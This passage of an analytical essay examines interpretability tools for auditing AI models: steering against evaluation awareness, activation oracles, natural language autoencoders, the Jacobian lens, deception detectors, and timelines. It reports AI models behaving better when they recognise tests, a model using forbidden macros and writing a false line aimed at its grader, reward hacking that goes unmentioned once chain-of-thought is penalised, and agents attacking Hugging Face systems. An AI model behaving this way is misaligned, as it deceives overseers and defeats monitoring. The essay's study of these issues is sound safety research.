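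The 8 or 9% is a rough estimate. Nine failures in 100 prompts are compatible with a true rate of about 4% to 16%, and the figure is more likely to be too high because it is the highest of 14 results. The steered Sonnet 4.5 was also not clearly better than Sonnet 4 on the honeypots, since the two differed by only two or three prompts.

Other tests were more encouraging. In scenarios about sabotaging research, Sonnet 4.5 recognised the test every time and never misbehaved. Steering raised its misbehaviour rate to only a few percent, whereas Sonnet 4 had misbehaved in more than 40% of cases. In scenarios about financial crime, Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested only 10% of the time, and steering produced no misbehaviour. The original tests were measuring both alignment and evaluation awareness, so Google DeepMind's account of the case goes too far in concluding that they were measuring only the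 latter.

Anthropic concluded only that the model's good behaviour depended partly on recognising tests. It pointed out that this need not involve scheming, because noticing a test could simply remind a model of its principles. It also could not rule out that some of the directions represented some ethics as well as evaluation awareness, in which case removing them would weaken both.

### Why a simple method was enough

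According to Google DeepMind, the best direction for evaluation awareness came from a single pair of prompts, and sparse autoencoders did not beat it despite years of work on them. This is probably because the researchers already knew what they were looking for and could describe it in a sentence. The two prompts share most of their content, including the assistant, the conversation and the user, so subtracting their activations cancels most of that and leaves roughly the difference between being tested and not being tested. An autoencoder has to divide up everything in the activations at once and may split evaluation awareness among several features about fiction, fakery and simulations.

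The team also needed very little understanding of the model. They could weaken its recognition of a test and tell from its behaviour whether the intervention had worked, without knowing how it recognised the test or how that recognition affected its choices.

This worked because the researchers already knew about the problem. If Sonnet 4.5 had never mentioned tests, they would have had less reason to write those two prompts. Interpretability let them estimate how much the model's awareness of being tested mattered. Without it, they could have written more realistic tests, but a capable model may recognize those as tests too.

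### Asking another model what the activations mean

Steering along a chosen direction can't reveal a concern nobody has thought of. Newer tools try to turn activations into words, so an auditor can read what a model is representing without choosing a concept first.

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), Karvonen, Chua and colleagues built one by putting placeholder tokens into a prompt and adding an activation v from the model under study to the oracle's own activation h at each placeholder:

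h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

The formula rescales v to the same length as h, so that neither outweighs the other. The rest of the prompt is an ordinary question, such as whether a text is positive. The oracle learned from about a million examples in which it had to answer questions about a model's instructions, classify texts, and guess the words just before or after an activation. Training an oracle for an 8-billion-parameter model took only 10 hours on a single advanced chip.

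A good score on such questions can be misleading, because the oracle might use the activations to reconstruct the text that the other model was reading and then answer from that text. This doesn't help an auditor who already has the text. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) gives this as one reason oracles are hard to evaluate, and tries to improve the oracles with better training conversations and activations from several layers.

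Karvonen and colleagues therefore tested the oracle on secrets that were not in the text. One set of models had learned to hint at a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier white-box method. On a task where models followed hidden instructions, it scored 59% against 52%. On two of three such tasks, it matched or beat the best black-box method, which was to have the model complete a user's message that began with words like "The secret is".

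With a score of 21%, the oracle got the secret word wrong about four times in five, and it rarely indicates when it is unsure because it has learned to give an answer. It is therefore better for suggesting what to investigate than for determining whether a model is hiding something. In AuditBench, activation oracles were among the strongest white-box tools, and one helped the agent find the model that was sceptical of AI laws in 14 of 16 runs.

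### Explanations that have to rebuild the activation

A leading question can prompt an oracle to invent a plausible answer. Natural language autoencoders, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in May 2026, avoid the question altogether. One language model, the verbaliser, turns an activation h into a short text z. Another, the reconstructor, sees only the text and tries to recover the activation. Training makes the error as small as possible:

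L = ‖h − R(z)‖²

The method uses the same idea as a sparse autoencoder, but with a paragraph of English instead of a list of feature strengths. If the text leaves out something important, the activation should be harder to rebuild from it. The finished versions recovered 60 to 80% of the variance in the activations.

This formula doesn't require the text to be true, or even readable, so the two models could in principle develop a private code. The researchers therefore first trained both on ordinary summaries. To check for a code, they paraphrased the explanations, translated them into French and shuffled their order. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, which suggests that the information was in the plain meaning of the words.

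The researchers also tested whether the explanations described something that affected the model's behaviour. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to finish a couplet with "rabbit", the explanation of its activation at the end of the previous line already mentioned rabbits. The researchers changed the rabbits to mice, rebuilt the activation from the edited explanation and steered the model with the difference. The model then often ended the couplet with "mouse" or "house", though the steering worked only about half the time.

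The explanations still contain many false statements. Given a passage on Korean historical records, the verbaliser named a particular source that the passage didn't mention. Broad themes are more reliable than details, and claims that recur over several neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true. Those rules come from checking claims about the text, and nobody can check claims about what the model was thinking in the same way.

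Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then returned to the auditing game. Agents with a natural language autoencoder could find the hidden objective without access to training data, which agents with earlier tools could not do reliably. Sparse autoencoders trained on the same generic text didn't help. In a typical success, the agent asked for a recipe, got one with chocolate in it, and found an explanation connecting the chocolate to known biases of reward models.

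This is the best result so far for internal tools in the game, but the agents had some help. The verbaliser started as a copy of the model under audit, so it inherited what that model had learned about the fictional Oxford study. The researchers also chose a layer where earlier work on the same model had located the concept. When they used a later layer, the explanations mentioned particular biases but not the reward models behind them. An auditor of an unfamiliar model would have to try many layers.

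### The Jacobian lens

In July 2026, Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which introduced the Jacobian lens. The lens lists the words that an activation makes the model more likely to say, either next or later, and it needs no second language model to write the explanation.

An older method, the logit lens, takes an activation from the middle of a model and converts it into word probabilities as if it came from the last layer. This gives poor results in early layers, because the model does not represent things in the same way throughout. The Jacobian lens adds a translation step. Researchers work out how a tiny change to an activation at one layer would change the final layer, at the same token and at all later ones. These effects form a table of numbers called a Jacobian. They average the Jacobians over 1,000 prompts to get one matrix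 J for each layer, and read an activation h like this:

lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(Jh))

Here J translates the activation into the terms of the final layer, norm adjusts its scale, W gives every word in the vocabulary a score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Averaging matters because, in a single prompt, an activation may affect a word for reasons specific to that prompt. The average over 1,000 prompts is closer to a general readiness to mention the idea.

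When Sonnet 4.5 counted to five while following an instruction to introspect, the lens showed "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. When researchers suppressed the J-space, the set of directions the lens finds, the model could still write fluently but struggled with more complex reasoning. In another experiment, they trained a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour improved even when nobody interrupted, and removing the resulting concepts from the J-space undid most of the improvement. So the words in the lens correspond to something the model uses. But the experiment also gives auditors a reason for caution, because it shows that training can put words like "honest" where the lens will find them.

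Anthropic deliberately trained two models to misbehave. The lens showed the words "reward" and "bias" in the one that exploited reward models, and "secretly" and "trick" in the one inclined to write malicious code. The researchers already knew what was wrong with both models, so this shows that the lens can reflect a known fault, but not whether an auditor would have recognised an unknown one from the same words.

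Unlike a verbaliser, the lens can't produce a made-up explanation, but it gives only a list of single tokens, and an auditor has to guess how the tokens are related. In roughly the first third of the model, the lists are mostly noise. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, reported an improved version, the J++ lens, in October. It sorts activations into clusters, calculates a Jacobian for each, and mostly discards the clusters that give poor readings. They found that it more reliably showed the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning, though Anthropic asks readers to treat the results as preliminary.

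### What internal evidence added to Anthropic's audits

In Anthropic's audits of commercial models, interpretability tools have mostly explained problems that someone had already noticed. The system card for Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, is typical. Anthropic reported isolated cases in its alignment tests where the model deceived by omission, such as leaving out concerning information about Anthropic, and then used interpretability to investigate them.

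In the audit of Opus 4.6 in early 2026, such a follow-up helped trace a fault to its cause. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe early versions of the model that sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language, which was noticeable without special tools. Explanations from the natural language autoencoder showed that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker long before it wrote any Russian, and before anything in the prompt suggested it. The team therefore suspected faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language. They searched the data and found such examples, a cause they could fix.

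In another case, automated behavioural tests found that Opus 4.6 sometimes ignored the results of its tools. Researchers gave it a sum whose answer was 491 and rigged its calculator to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The explanations suggested that it had worked out 491 in advance and relied on its own answer, rather than deliberately lying about what the tool had returned. They referred to deception only at the point where it gave the number. Circuit tracing supported this account by showing that the model's earlier answer influenced its response more than the calculator's did. Interpretability helped to make this finding less alarming.

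Intent was also the issue in a training transcript from Claude Mythos Preview. The model had instructions not to use macros, a kind of programming shortcut. It used one anyway and added a line to its script stating that it hadn't. Its written output didn't discuss why. The explanations described the line as a way to mislead whoever was grading the task. A careful reader of the script could have caught the macro and the false statement, but would have had to guess whether the model was thinking about a grader.

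To test that kind of reading, the researchers set up a toy version in which they asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, while a note in its instructions revealed that even numbers would earn a reward. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the reward did appear in the explanations. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanations and steered the model accordingly, it gave odd numbers much more often. This is good evidence that the explanations had picked up a belief that was driving the answer, but it is indirect evidence about Mythos Preview, where nobody reported a similar intervention.

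Silent evaluation awareness is the best candidate for a problem that showed up inside a model but not in its words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled 50 tokens from each of Opus 4.6's responses to 16 sets of tests. They counted a response as aware if the explanation of any one of those tokens referred to a test. By this measure, more than 5% of responses were aware in 10 of the 16 sets, and in 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned a test in its output. The measure also flagged 2 of 50 transcripts from Anthropic's own everyday coding, and both were conversations about designing tests.

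The measure counts a response as aware if the method flags even one of the 50 tokens it checks, so it is sensitive to mistakes. If the method wrongly flagged one token in a thousand, it would wrongly flag about 5% of responses. On a test that tempts the model to commit blackmail, it also found less awareness than the model openly expressed, because the 50 tokens often didn't include the relevant passage. The researchers recommend the measure only for comparisons, where it behaved as expected. Measured awareness rose when they steered the model towards thinking it was in a test, and fell when they steered it away. It fell or stayed the same when they rewrote the prompts to be more realistic.

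The researchers acknowledge that asking the model whether it had been in a test might also have worked. But the question could lead the model to work out something it hadn't considered at the time, and a deceptive model could lie.

By June 2026, Anthropic was reporting that Claude Sonnet 5 was significantly more likely than earlier models to mention that it was being tested, and that its internal representations largely distinguished tests from real use. The effect on its behaviour had been modest so far.

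## Could interpretability ever show that a model is safe?

Interpretability tools have helped explain faults in Anthropic's models, but before releasing a model, a developer also wants to know that no serious fault remains, which is much harder to establish. Auditors can show that a model is deceptive with one good example, which they can confirm in other ways, such as steering the model and watching what it does. If they find no example, they have nothing to follow up, and they still have to rule out deception in every part of the model and on every input before they can conclude that the model isn't deceptive.

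### Nanda's argument

In his May 2025 reply to Amodei, Neel Nanda argued that interpretability will probably never rule out deception with high reliability, by which he meant something like a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe.

His first premise is that the methods are noisy. Dictionaries leave concepts out and reconstruct activations imperfectly, and researchers can misread what they do find, even with good experimental evidence. In a July 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, Nanda described a well-known experiment in which researchers edited a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. When someone asked how to get to the tower, the model gave directions to Rome, so the edit seemed to have replaced the stored fact. Later work suggested that the edit had only drowned the fact out, because the model also answered "Rome" when someone mentioned the Eiffel Tower and then asked where Barack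 Obama was born.

Nanda's second premise is that there is no ground truth for what a model "really" thinks. Interpretability researchers have no equivalent of the biopsy that doctors can use to check a scan, so they have to judge explanations by proxies, and several explanations can do well on the same proxies. Barez and colleagues give an example from small networks that had learned group operations, which are rules for combining things such as rotations. One team explained the networks' algorithm in 2023. A second team argued in 2024 that this explanation was incomplete and proposed another. In 2025 a third team found both explanations incomplete and offered one that covered them both. All three teams knew exactly what task the networks performed, but nobody knows this about a model that may have hidden aims.

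The third premise is that a mechanism the tools have missed looks the same as one that doesn't exist. Barez and colleagues imagine an audit that covers 30% of a model's computation and finds no deception circuit. If such a circuit is equally likely to be anywhere in the computation, and the auditors would always recognise it in the part they examine, this result lowers a 10% chance of deception only to about 7%. Examining the most suspicious features would make a clean result stronger evidence, but a feature with a harmless description can still contribute to deception.

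Finally, small unexplained parts of a model may matter. Nanda thinks that models have some clean structure and a long tail of messy rules and special cases. He guesses that important capabilities, including deception, are in the clean part, but he doesn't know whether auditors would need to understand 90% of a model or 99.99%. One reader replied that 99.9% would be enough, because developers could run only the part they understood. Others answered that no existing explanation came close to that, even for the small parts of models that researchers had studied, and that parts which make sense individually might still do something unexpected together.

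Nanda applied the same standard to black-box methods. One of their weaknesses is that models can recognise tests, but he thought it unfair to dwell on this while assuming that interpretability had no equally basic weaknesses. He doubted both approaches partly because people should rarely be very confident about any complex property of a complex system in situations they can't predict.

He made an exception for research done by large numbers of advanced AI systems, because he didn't feel able to forecast its results. That exception matters more now that agents can describe millions of neurons. Automation could reduce the noise and shrink the unexplained part of a model. It is less clear how automation would supply the missing ground truth, because a million extra researchers would still need a way to check which of their explanations were right.

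### How much a clean result is worth

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is deceptive. The developer has a test with a sensitivity of 95%, which means that it flags 95% of deceptive models, and it wrongly flags 5% of safe ones. But the 95% comes from familiar kinds of deception, and on an unfamiliar kind the sensitivity might be only 50%. Out of 1,000 such models, 100 would be deceptive and 900 safe:

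| | Sensitivity 95% | Sensitivity 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive models that pass | 5 | 50 |
| Safe models that pass | 855 | 855 |
| Chance that a model that passes is deceptive | 0.6% | 5.5% |
| Deceptive models that the test flags | 95 | 50 |
| Safe models that the test flags | 45 | 45 |
| Chance that a flagged model is deceptive | 68% | 53% |

With the lower sensitivity, a model that passes the test is almost ten times as likely to be deceptive, but an alarm is nearly as informative. At either sensitivity, a flagged model is more likely than not to be deceptive, and the developer should investigate it. Not knowing a test's sensitivity is therefore a much bigger problem for someone who wants to show that a model is safe than for someone looking for faults.

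The developer could assume a mix of the two kinds. If four in five of the 100 deceptive models are of the familiar kind, 14 will pass, and a clean result leaves a 1.6% chance that a model is deceptive. But 10 of those 14 will be of the unfamiliar kind, which the developer knows least about.

### Why planted faults can't settle it

To find out which column of the table applies, researchers would have to try the test on models they knew to be deceptive in the relevant way. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that nobody has such models. The paper focuses on strategic deception, in which a system systematically tries to cause a false belief to achieve some outcome.

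They compare it with deception in animals. A stick insect misleads predators with its body and can't stop doing so. A dog may whine at the door as if it needed the toilet because whining has got it into the garden before, not because it has any idea what its owner believes. A poker player bluffs because of what the bluff will make an opponent think, and would act differently against a different opponent. A language model that has learned to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice is probably more like the dog. A detector that catches this model might miss one that bluffs. The same doubt applies to many of the planted faults in auditing games.

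Researchers often get a model to deceive by giving it a role that calls for lying, but then it may only be roleplaying. Smith and colleagues checked for this using prompts from MASK, a widely used honesty benchmark. When they told Google's Gemini that it could stop roleplaying, it almost always dropped the role and said what it really was. In other cases the prompt seemed to change what the model believed, so a statement that looked like a lie may have been sincere.

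Researchers first hoped to avoid these problems by training a known belief into a model and then training it to lie about that belief. But ordinary fine-tuning trains behaviour, so the model may learn to give false answers automatically rather than to deceive strategically. Training on invented documents sometimes implants a belief, but it is less reliable when the belief is implausible. Researchers usually check for the belief by questioning the model, which no longer works once they have trained it to hide the answer, and the better it lies, the harder it is to confirm that the training succeeded. Planting beliefs that also affect other behaviour partly solves this. For example, a model that believes its user is a woman may give different advice even if it never admits to the belief.

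Labels from the chain of thought have a different weakness. If a model writes down a plan to deceive someone, researchers can be fairly sure that it is being deceptive. But a detector that does well on such cases may be responding only to the written plan, and so could miss deception with no written plan, which is the kind people worry about most.

Smith and colleagues don't predict that detectors will fail. A detector that learned from simple lies might also work on strategic ones, but nobody can currently demonstrate this. To show with 95% confidence that a test misses fewer than 5% of strategically deceptive models, researchers would need 59 confirmed examples and no misses. To meet Nanda's standard of 99.9%, they would need about 3,000. Most of these problems apply equally to black-box detection, such as asking a model whether it has just lied.

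### What training does to a test

Even a good test could stop working if developers trained the model on its results, because the model might learn to pass the test without behaving better.

Google reported an example in October 2026, although it involved written reasoning and not activations. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for reward hacking, or scoring well without doing the task as intended, was accidentally applied to the model's chain of thought. The details come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). The run was small and not part of any production model. During training, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent, while signs of hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model didn't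 mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Anyone who looked only at the reasoning would have thought the model was improving. If the 26% is a fair measure of the number of hacks, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start, and those the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to about 46. A monitor that depended on the model mentioning its hacks could have caught at most 89% of them at the start and 64% at the end. In a comparable run where the training process could not see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the change, and Google cites the case as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

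The general lesson applies to activations too, although the figures don't, because penalizing any signal rewards the model for weakening it, whatever the signal is supposed to measure. A model can take a shortcut without mentioning it in its reasoning, but not without the internal information that the shortcut requires. It may therefore be harder to make a fault undetectable to a probe through training than to remove signs of it from the text. However, developers can calculate exactly how each weight affects a probe's score, so training directly on that score could put much more precise pressure on the probe than there was on the text. Google's published figures don't show whether a probe would have caught the hacks that the model didn't mention in its reasoning.

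### Should developers train with interpretability?

Some AI safety researchers call training on a model's internals "the most forbidden technique". Amodei shares their concern and wants to keep interpretability as a test that models aren't trained on. Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (2026) argues for training on internals. Developers currently train a model, test it, adjust the data and try again. Goodfire wants them to see what the model is about to learn from each example and choose which parts to keep.

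Goodfire gives the example of a text that solves a maths problem in the voice of a pirate. A model trained on many such texts gets better at maths but also starts talking like a pirate. Goodfire used a sparse autoencoder to break the change that one text makes to the model into labelled features, some for maths and others for pirate speech. A developer could then keep the maths and reject the pirate speech. Deleting the pirate directions from each update doesn't work, because the model learns the same thing another way. Goodfire says that other algorithms do work, and that the main principle is to avoid working against what the training teaches.

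Goodfire accepts that simple methods of training against a probe make the probe less effective. In its work on hallucinations, or invented facts, it ran the probe on a frozen copy of the model, one whose weights did not change during training, and used the probe's scores as rewards. Goodfire reports that hallucinations fell, that the method kept working over billions of tokens of training, and that the probe could still detect hallucinations when run on the trained model.

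This is evidence against the view that training always ruins a probe. But hallucinations are an unusually favourable case, because people can check the facts to see whether the model has improved. If developers trained a model using a probe for hidden aims and the probe stopped detecting any, they would have no similar way to check whether the aims were gone. Goodfire also has a commercial interest in the answer. The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop* reports that the company announced the new research programme alongside a $150 million funding round that valued it at $1.25 billion.

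Goodfire suggests preserving an independent check by training with one set of interpretability tools and testing with another. How well this works depends on how different the tools are. Two probes that rely on the same direction in the activations would probably deteriorate together, even if different teams built them. A probe and a method based on the model's weights might not, but measuring that would require confirmed examples of deception, which researchers lack.

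Nanda defended research on using model internals in training, though not necessarily the practice itself, in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026). He pointed out that he and other safety researchers had already worked on the subject. He didn't know whether using the practice on frontier models would do more good than harm, but he thought not finding out would be a clear mistake. He also thought it would be very awkward to fit into the way companies train those models now.

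*The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems will probably look like "training on interp"* argues that developers may end up needing to use interpretability tools in training. Finding a direction that shows when a model is reward hacking is hard, but rewriting the model's goals by hand is much harder, so developers who want to change something inside a model will probably have to do it through training.

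A more cautious defence, *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, accepts the critics' objection to the straightforward version but offers the human brain as a reason for hope. People feel good when they believe a friend is happy, even if the friend is far away, so the brain's reward system seems to respond to particular activity in the brain's learned model of the world. If so, a reward based on internal states can work. However, the analogy doesn't show how to build one for a language model or how to confirm that it worked.

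Goodfire and the critics disagree less than the word "forbidden" suggests. Both accept that the simple method fails and that developers need some test they haven't used in training. They disagree about whether anyone can keep such a test once companies start training with related tools.

### Guarantees about part of a model

Auditors who find no problems can report that result more honestly by narrowing the claim. Barez and colleagues recommend that auditors state what fraction of the model they examined and which tools they used. For example, they could report that they found no deception circuit among the 10% of components with the highest attribution scores, which measure how much each component contributes to the output. Others can check this finding, but it gives no assurance about the remaining 90%.

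A mathematical proof could cover every input, including those nobody has thought of. The main obstacle is the number of possible inputs. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰ prompts of only ten tokens, so a proof can't check them one by one. It would have to use the model's structure to cover enormous numbers of prompts at once, and nobody knows how to do this for a frontier model.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is looking for what it calls heuristic arguments, which are weaker than proofs. A heuristic argument uses a network's weights to estimate how often the network will do something, and treats two quantities as unrelated until someone finds a connection between them. Suppose a model does something catastrophic only when two internal conditions hold together, and each holds on one input in a million. The first estimate is one catastrophe in a trillion inputs, which ordinary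 testing would almost certainly miss. If researchers then discover that the same kind of prompt causes both conditions, the estimate could rise to one in a million. Such an estimate is less final than a proof, but it improves as people learn more and could still be very useful.

Someone also has to say precisely what the model should never do, and nobody can write "deceive people" as a formula. To get around this, ARC has proposed explaining a model's behaviour on inputs that researchers trust, then flagging any later output that the explanation doesn't account for. Researchers wouldn't need to define deception in advance, only to notice that the model was acting for an unusual reason.

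The work is still far from frontier models. In 2024, ARC researchers tried to estimate the chance that small language models would produce particular very rare outputs. Modelling the activations gave better estimates than random sampling, but searching for inputs that produced the outputs did better still. If ARC's Jacob Hilton is right about how little anyone understands of frontier models, there is not yet an explanation of them on which to base a heuristic argument.

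### How much certainty a decision needs

Nanda told Wiblin that people shouldn't expect certainty from any field of safety, and that "mediumly reliably finding deceptive AI is incredibly helpful". On this view, a clean scan could still change a decision even though it isn't conclusive.

Whether the developer should release the model depends on the stakes. Suppose releasing a safe model brings a benefit of 1, and releasing a deceptive one does 10 times as much harm. Release is then worthwhile if the chance of deception is below about 9%. Before the test the chance was 10%, so the developer should hold the model back. After a clean result it is 0.6% if the test's sensitivity is 95% and 5.5% if it is 50%, so the developer can release the model without knowing which sensitivity is right. If the harm is 50 times the benefit, the limit is about 2%, and the developer should release the model at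 95% sensitivity but not at 50%.

If the harm is 1,000 times the benefit, the limit is 0.1%, and neither figure meets it. With the same starting estimate and false alarm rate, the test would need a sensitivity above 99.1%. To demonstrate that, it would have to catch all of about 350 confirmed cases of strategic deception.

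## Will the tools be ready before they are needed?

Even a test that met this standard would be of little use if it arrived after the models people wanted to inspect. The strategy depends on the tools becoming good enough before people need them, and both dates are vague.

Whether interpretability tools are good enough depends on what they are used for. A probe for harmful requests already works well, but nobody can yet show that any tool detects strategic deception. Researchers have no confirmed cases of strategic deception to test tools on, so the tools could become good enough without anyone being able to prove it. The standard also rises as models improve, so a tool that is good enough for the models of 2028 might not be for those of 2029.

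People already need the tools in a weak sense. In July 2026, OpenAI agents working on a coding benchmark attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. But VandeHei and Allen report that one agent had described the attack as "outside intended scope", so investigators could learn its reasoning by reading what it wrote. The tools matter most for the strategy when a model could do irreversible harm and would hide its intentions from every other kind of test. Such a model could exist inside a company for months before release, or it might never exist if ordinary training works. Amodei's "country of geniuses in a datacenter" is a convenient stand-in for such a model, though the phrase describes only what AI could do and leaves open whether it would deceive anyone.

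### A toy model of the two dates

Amodei bets that the "MRI for AI" will arrive between 2030 and 2035. Suppose it is equally likely to arrive at any time in that period, and that the need for it is equally likely to arise at any time between 2027 and 2033. The second range starts near Amodei's forecast for powerful AI and runs to 2033 because he later said powerful AI could be considerably further off.

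The tools can come first only if both dates fall between 2030 and 2033. The chance of that is 3/6 for the need and 3/5 for the tools. If both do fall in those three years, either is equally likely to come first:

P(tools first) = 3/6 × 3/5 × 1/2 = 15%

If something delays the need by two years, its range becomes 2029 to 2035. The tools are then certain to arrive between 2030 and 2035, and the need has a 5/6 chance of doing so:

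P(tools first) = 5/6 × 1 × 1/2 ≈ 42%

| Change to the model | Chance that the tools come first |
|---|---|
| The need comes one year earlier | 7% |
| No change | 15% |
| The need comes one year later | 27% |
| The need comes two years later | 42% |
| The tools come two years earlier | 42% |
| The need comes three years later | 58% |

These inputs are only illustrative, because Amodei offered a bet rather than a set of probabilities, and the range for when the tools will be needed is a guess. The model is more useful for showing how much extra time would help. Each of the first three years gained adds 12 to 17 percentage points to the chance that the tools are ready in time, whether the tools arrive earlier or the need arrives later.

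The calculation also assumes that the date the tools are needed and the date they are ready are independent, which overstates the strategy's chances. Fast AI research would probably bring both dates forward, and slow research would push both back. In the extreme case, where both dates always fall at the same point in their ranges, the tools are never ready before they are needed. For example, if they are needed in 2030, halfway through the first range, they are ready in mid-2032, halfway through the second.

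Finally, the model has a single point at which the tools count as ready, but unfinished tools may still do some good. Amodei described the race as "not an all-or-nothing matter", because each advance makes it easier to diagnose problems.

### How fast AI is moving

The best-known measure of AI's pace comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported in November that it was doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models had reached up to 27 hours, on a new and harder set of tasks with checkable answers.

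Doubling every 3.6 months is a tenfold increase each year. If this rate continued until the start of 2030, the earliest date in Amodei's range for the MRI, the time horizon would be more than 33,000 hours, or nearly 17 working years. Extrapolating an exponential over three years doesn't give a reliable forecast, but even if the trend slows a lot, the MRI will have to work on models very different from the ones researchers are developing it on.

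According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has called METR's measure the best available for extrapolating to very capable AI. The measure is noisy, though. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, forecast that the horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, Claude Opus 4.6 already had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that she thought her forecast had been much too conservative. The plausible range for the Opus 4.6 estimate was 5 to 66 hours. November's figure of 27 hours is close to her original forecast, but METR changed the tasks, so it doesn't show that the forecast was right.

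This uncertainty has a limited effect on the race. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. Systematic errors in the human completion times could make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3, but that is only about four months of progress at the current pace.

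A more serious doubt is that progress on checkable tasks may not carry over to other kinds of work. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, so developers can train models on enormous numbers of problems. If dangerous abilities depend more on judgement, the tools may be needed later than the time horizon suggests.

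AI companies have also begun to measure how much of their own research AI does. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated that its agents completed without help 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks they were given in October, up from 23% in March. The success rate on four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13% to 35%, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Some of the improvement may have come from researchers learning which tasks to delegate. The researchers still complained about the agents' judgement and "AI slop". They credited humans with a sample of the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said OpenAI's coding agent had helped generate key insights for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

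Claude led 26% of AI research and development work at Anthropic in August, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic counts Claude as leading when it does most of a task from a broad prompt, with a person supervising. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at 1.9 times their historical rate on clearly defined tasks, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8, and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the speed-up. The assessment wasn't a controlled experiment, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

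At 1.9 times the old rate, five years of progress takes a little over two and a half years. Amodei made his 5-to-10-year bet before this acceleration, assuming that interpretability would continue on its existing path. Unless interpretability has sped up as much as everything else, the gap between his two forecasts has widened.

Anthropic writes in its Roadmap that, as soon as early 2027, its systems could plausibly automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, told an audience in Toronto in November that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He meant that AI systems would "call the shots", and that anyone who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military (Wells 2026, *Driverless*).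 His underlying worry is that training rewards models for high scores and not for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading (Field 2026, *'Sock puppets'*).

A week later he gave higher probabilities in an interview, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026). If developers didn't slow down, he saw perhaps a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year. He put the chance of a takeover in that year at closer to 10% than 1%. He was speaking as a private citizen, and these estimates are one expert's judgements.

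Putting his one in three into the toy model changes the result only slightly. If the need has a one in three chance of arriving in 2027, and is otherwise equally likely to arrive at any time between 2028 and 2033, the chance that the tools come first falls from 15% to 12%. The change is small because the tools already came too late in every scenario where the need arrived before 2030, though an earlier need does make the world more dangerous.

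### No comparable measure for interpretability

The time horizon tracks how fast AI's abilities are improving, but no public measure does the same for interpretability. Researchers usually show that a new tool beats the previous one on tests they chose themselves. Ayonrinde and Lindsey, for example, compared their J++ lens with two earlier lenses on their own evaluations. Those results don't show how the J++ lens compares with a natural language autoencoder, or how much closer either tool brings researchers to detecting most problems. Google DeepMind's interpretability team has made empirical feedback on chosen problems central to its work, but it too lacks a common scale for measuring progress.

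Interpretability tools have shown scattered signs of progress. For example, natural language autoencoders succeeded in the auditing game, and activation oracles scored better on secret words. These gains are large, but each comes from a single comparison, so nobody can calculate a doubling time from them.

AuditBench comes closest to a common scale, since anyone can test a new tool on the same 56 models. A measure more like METR's would grade hidden faults by how long a skilled team takes to find them with every available method. A tool's score would be the difficulty at which it finds half of the faults. The hard part would be keeping the models up to date. If researchers kept testing their tools on models from 2025, the scores could rise every year while the tools fell further behind frontier models.

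Without such a measure, no one, including Anthropic, can tell whether interpretability is catching up, even if they can sincerely say it is progressing quickly.

### More of the reasoning is out of sight

Developers have partly made up for weak interpretability tools by reading a model's chain of thought. This works best on hard tasks, because a transformer passes each token through a fixed number of layers and can take only a limited number of reasoning steps before it has to write something down and read it back. If a harmful plan requires ten steps, a model that can take only three without writing has to put some of the plan into its text, though it might disguise it, while a model that can take all ten need not write any of it.

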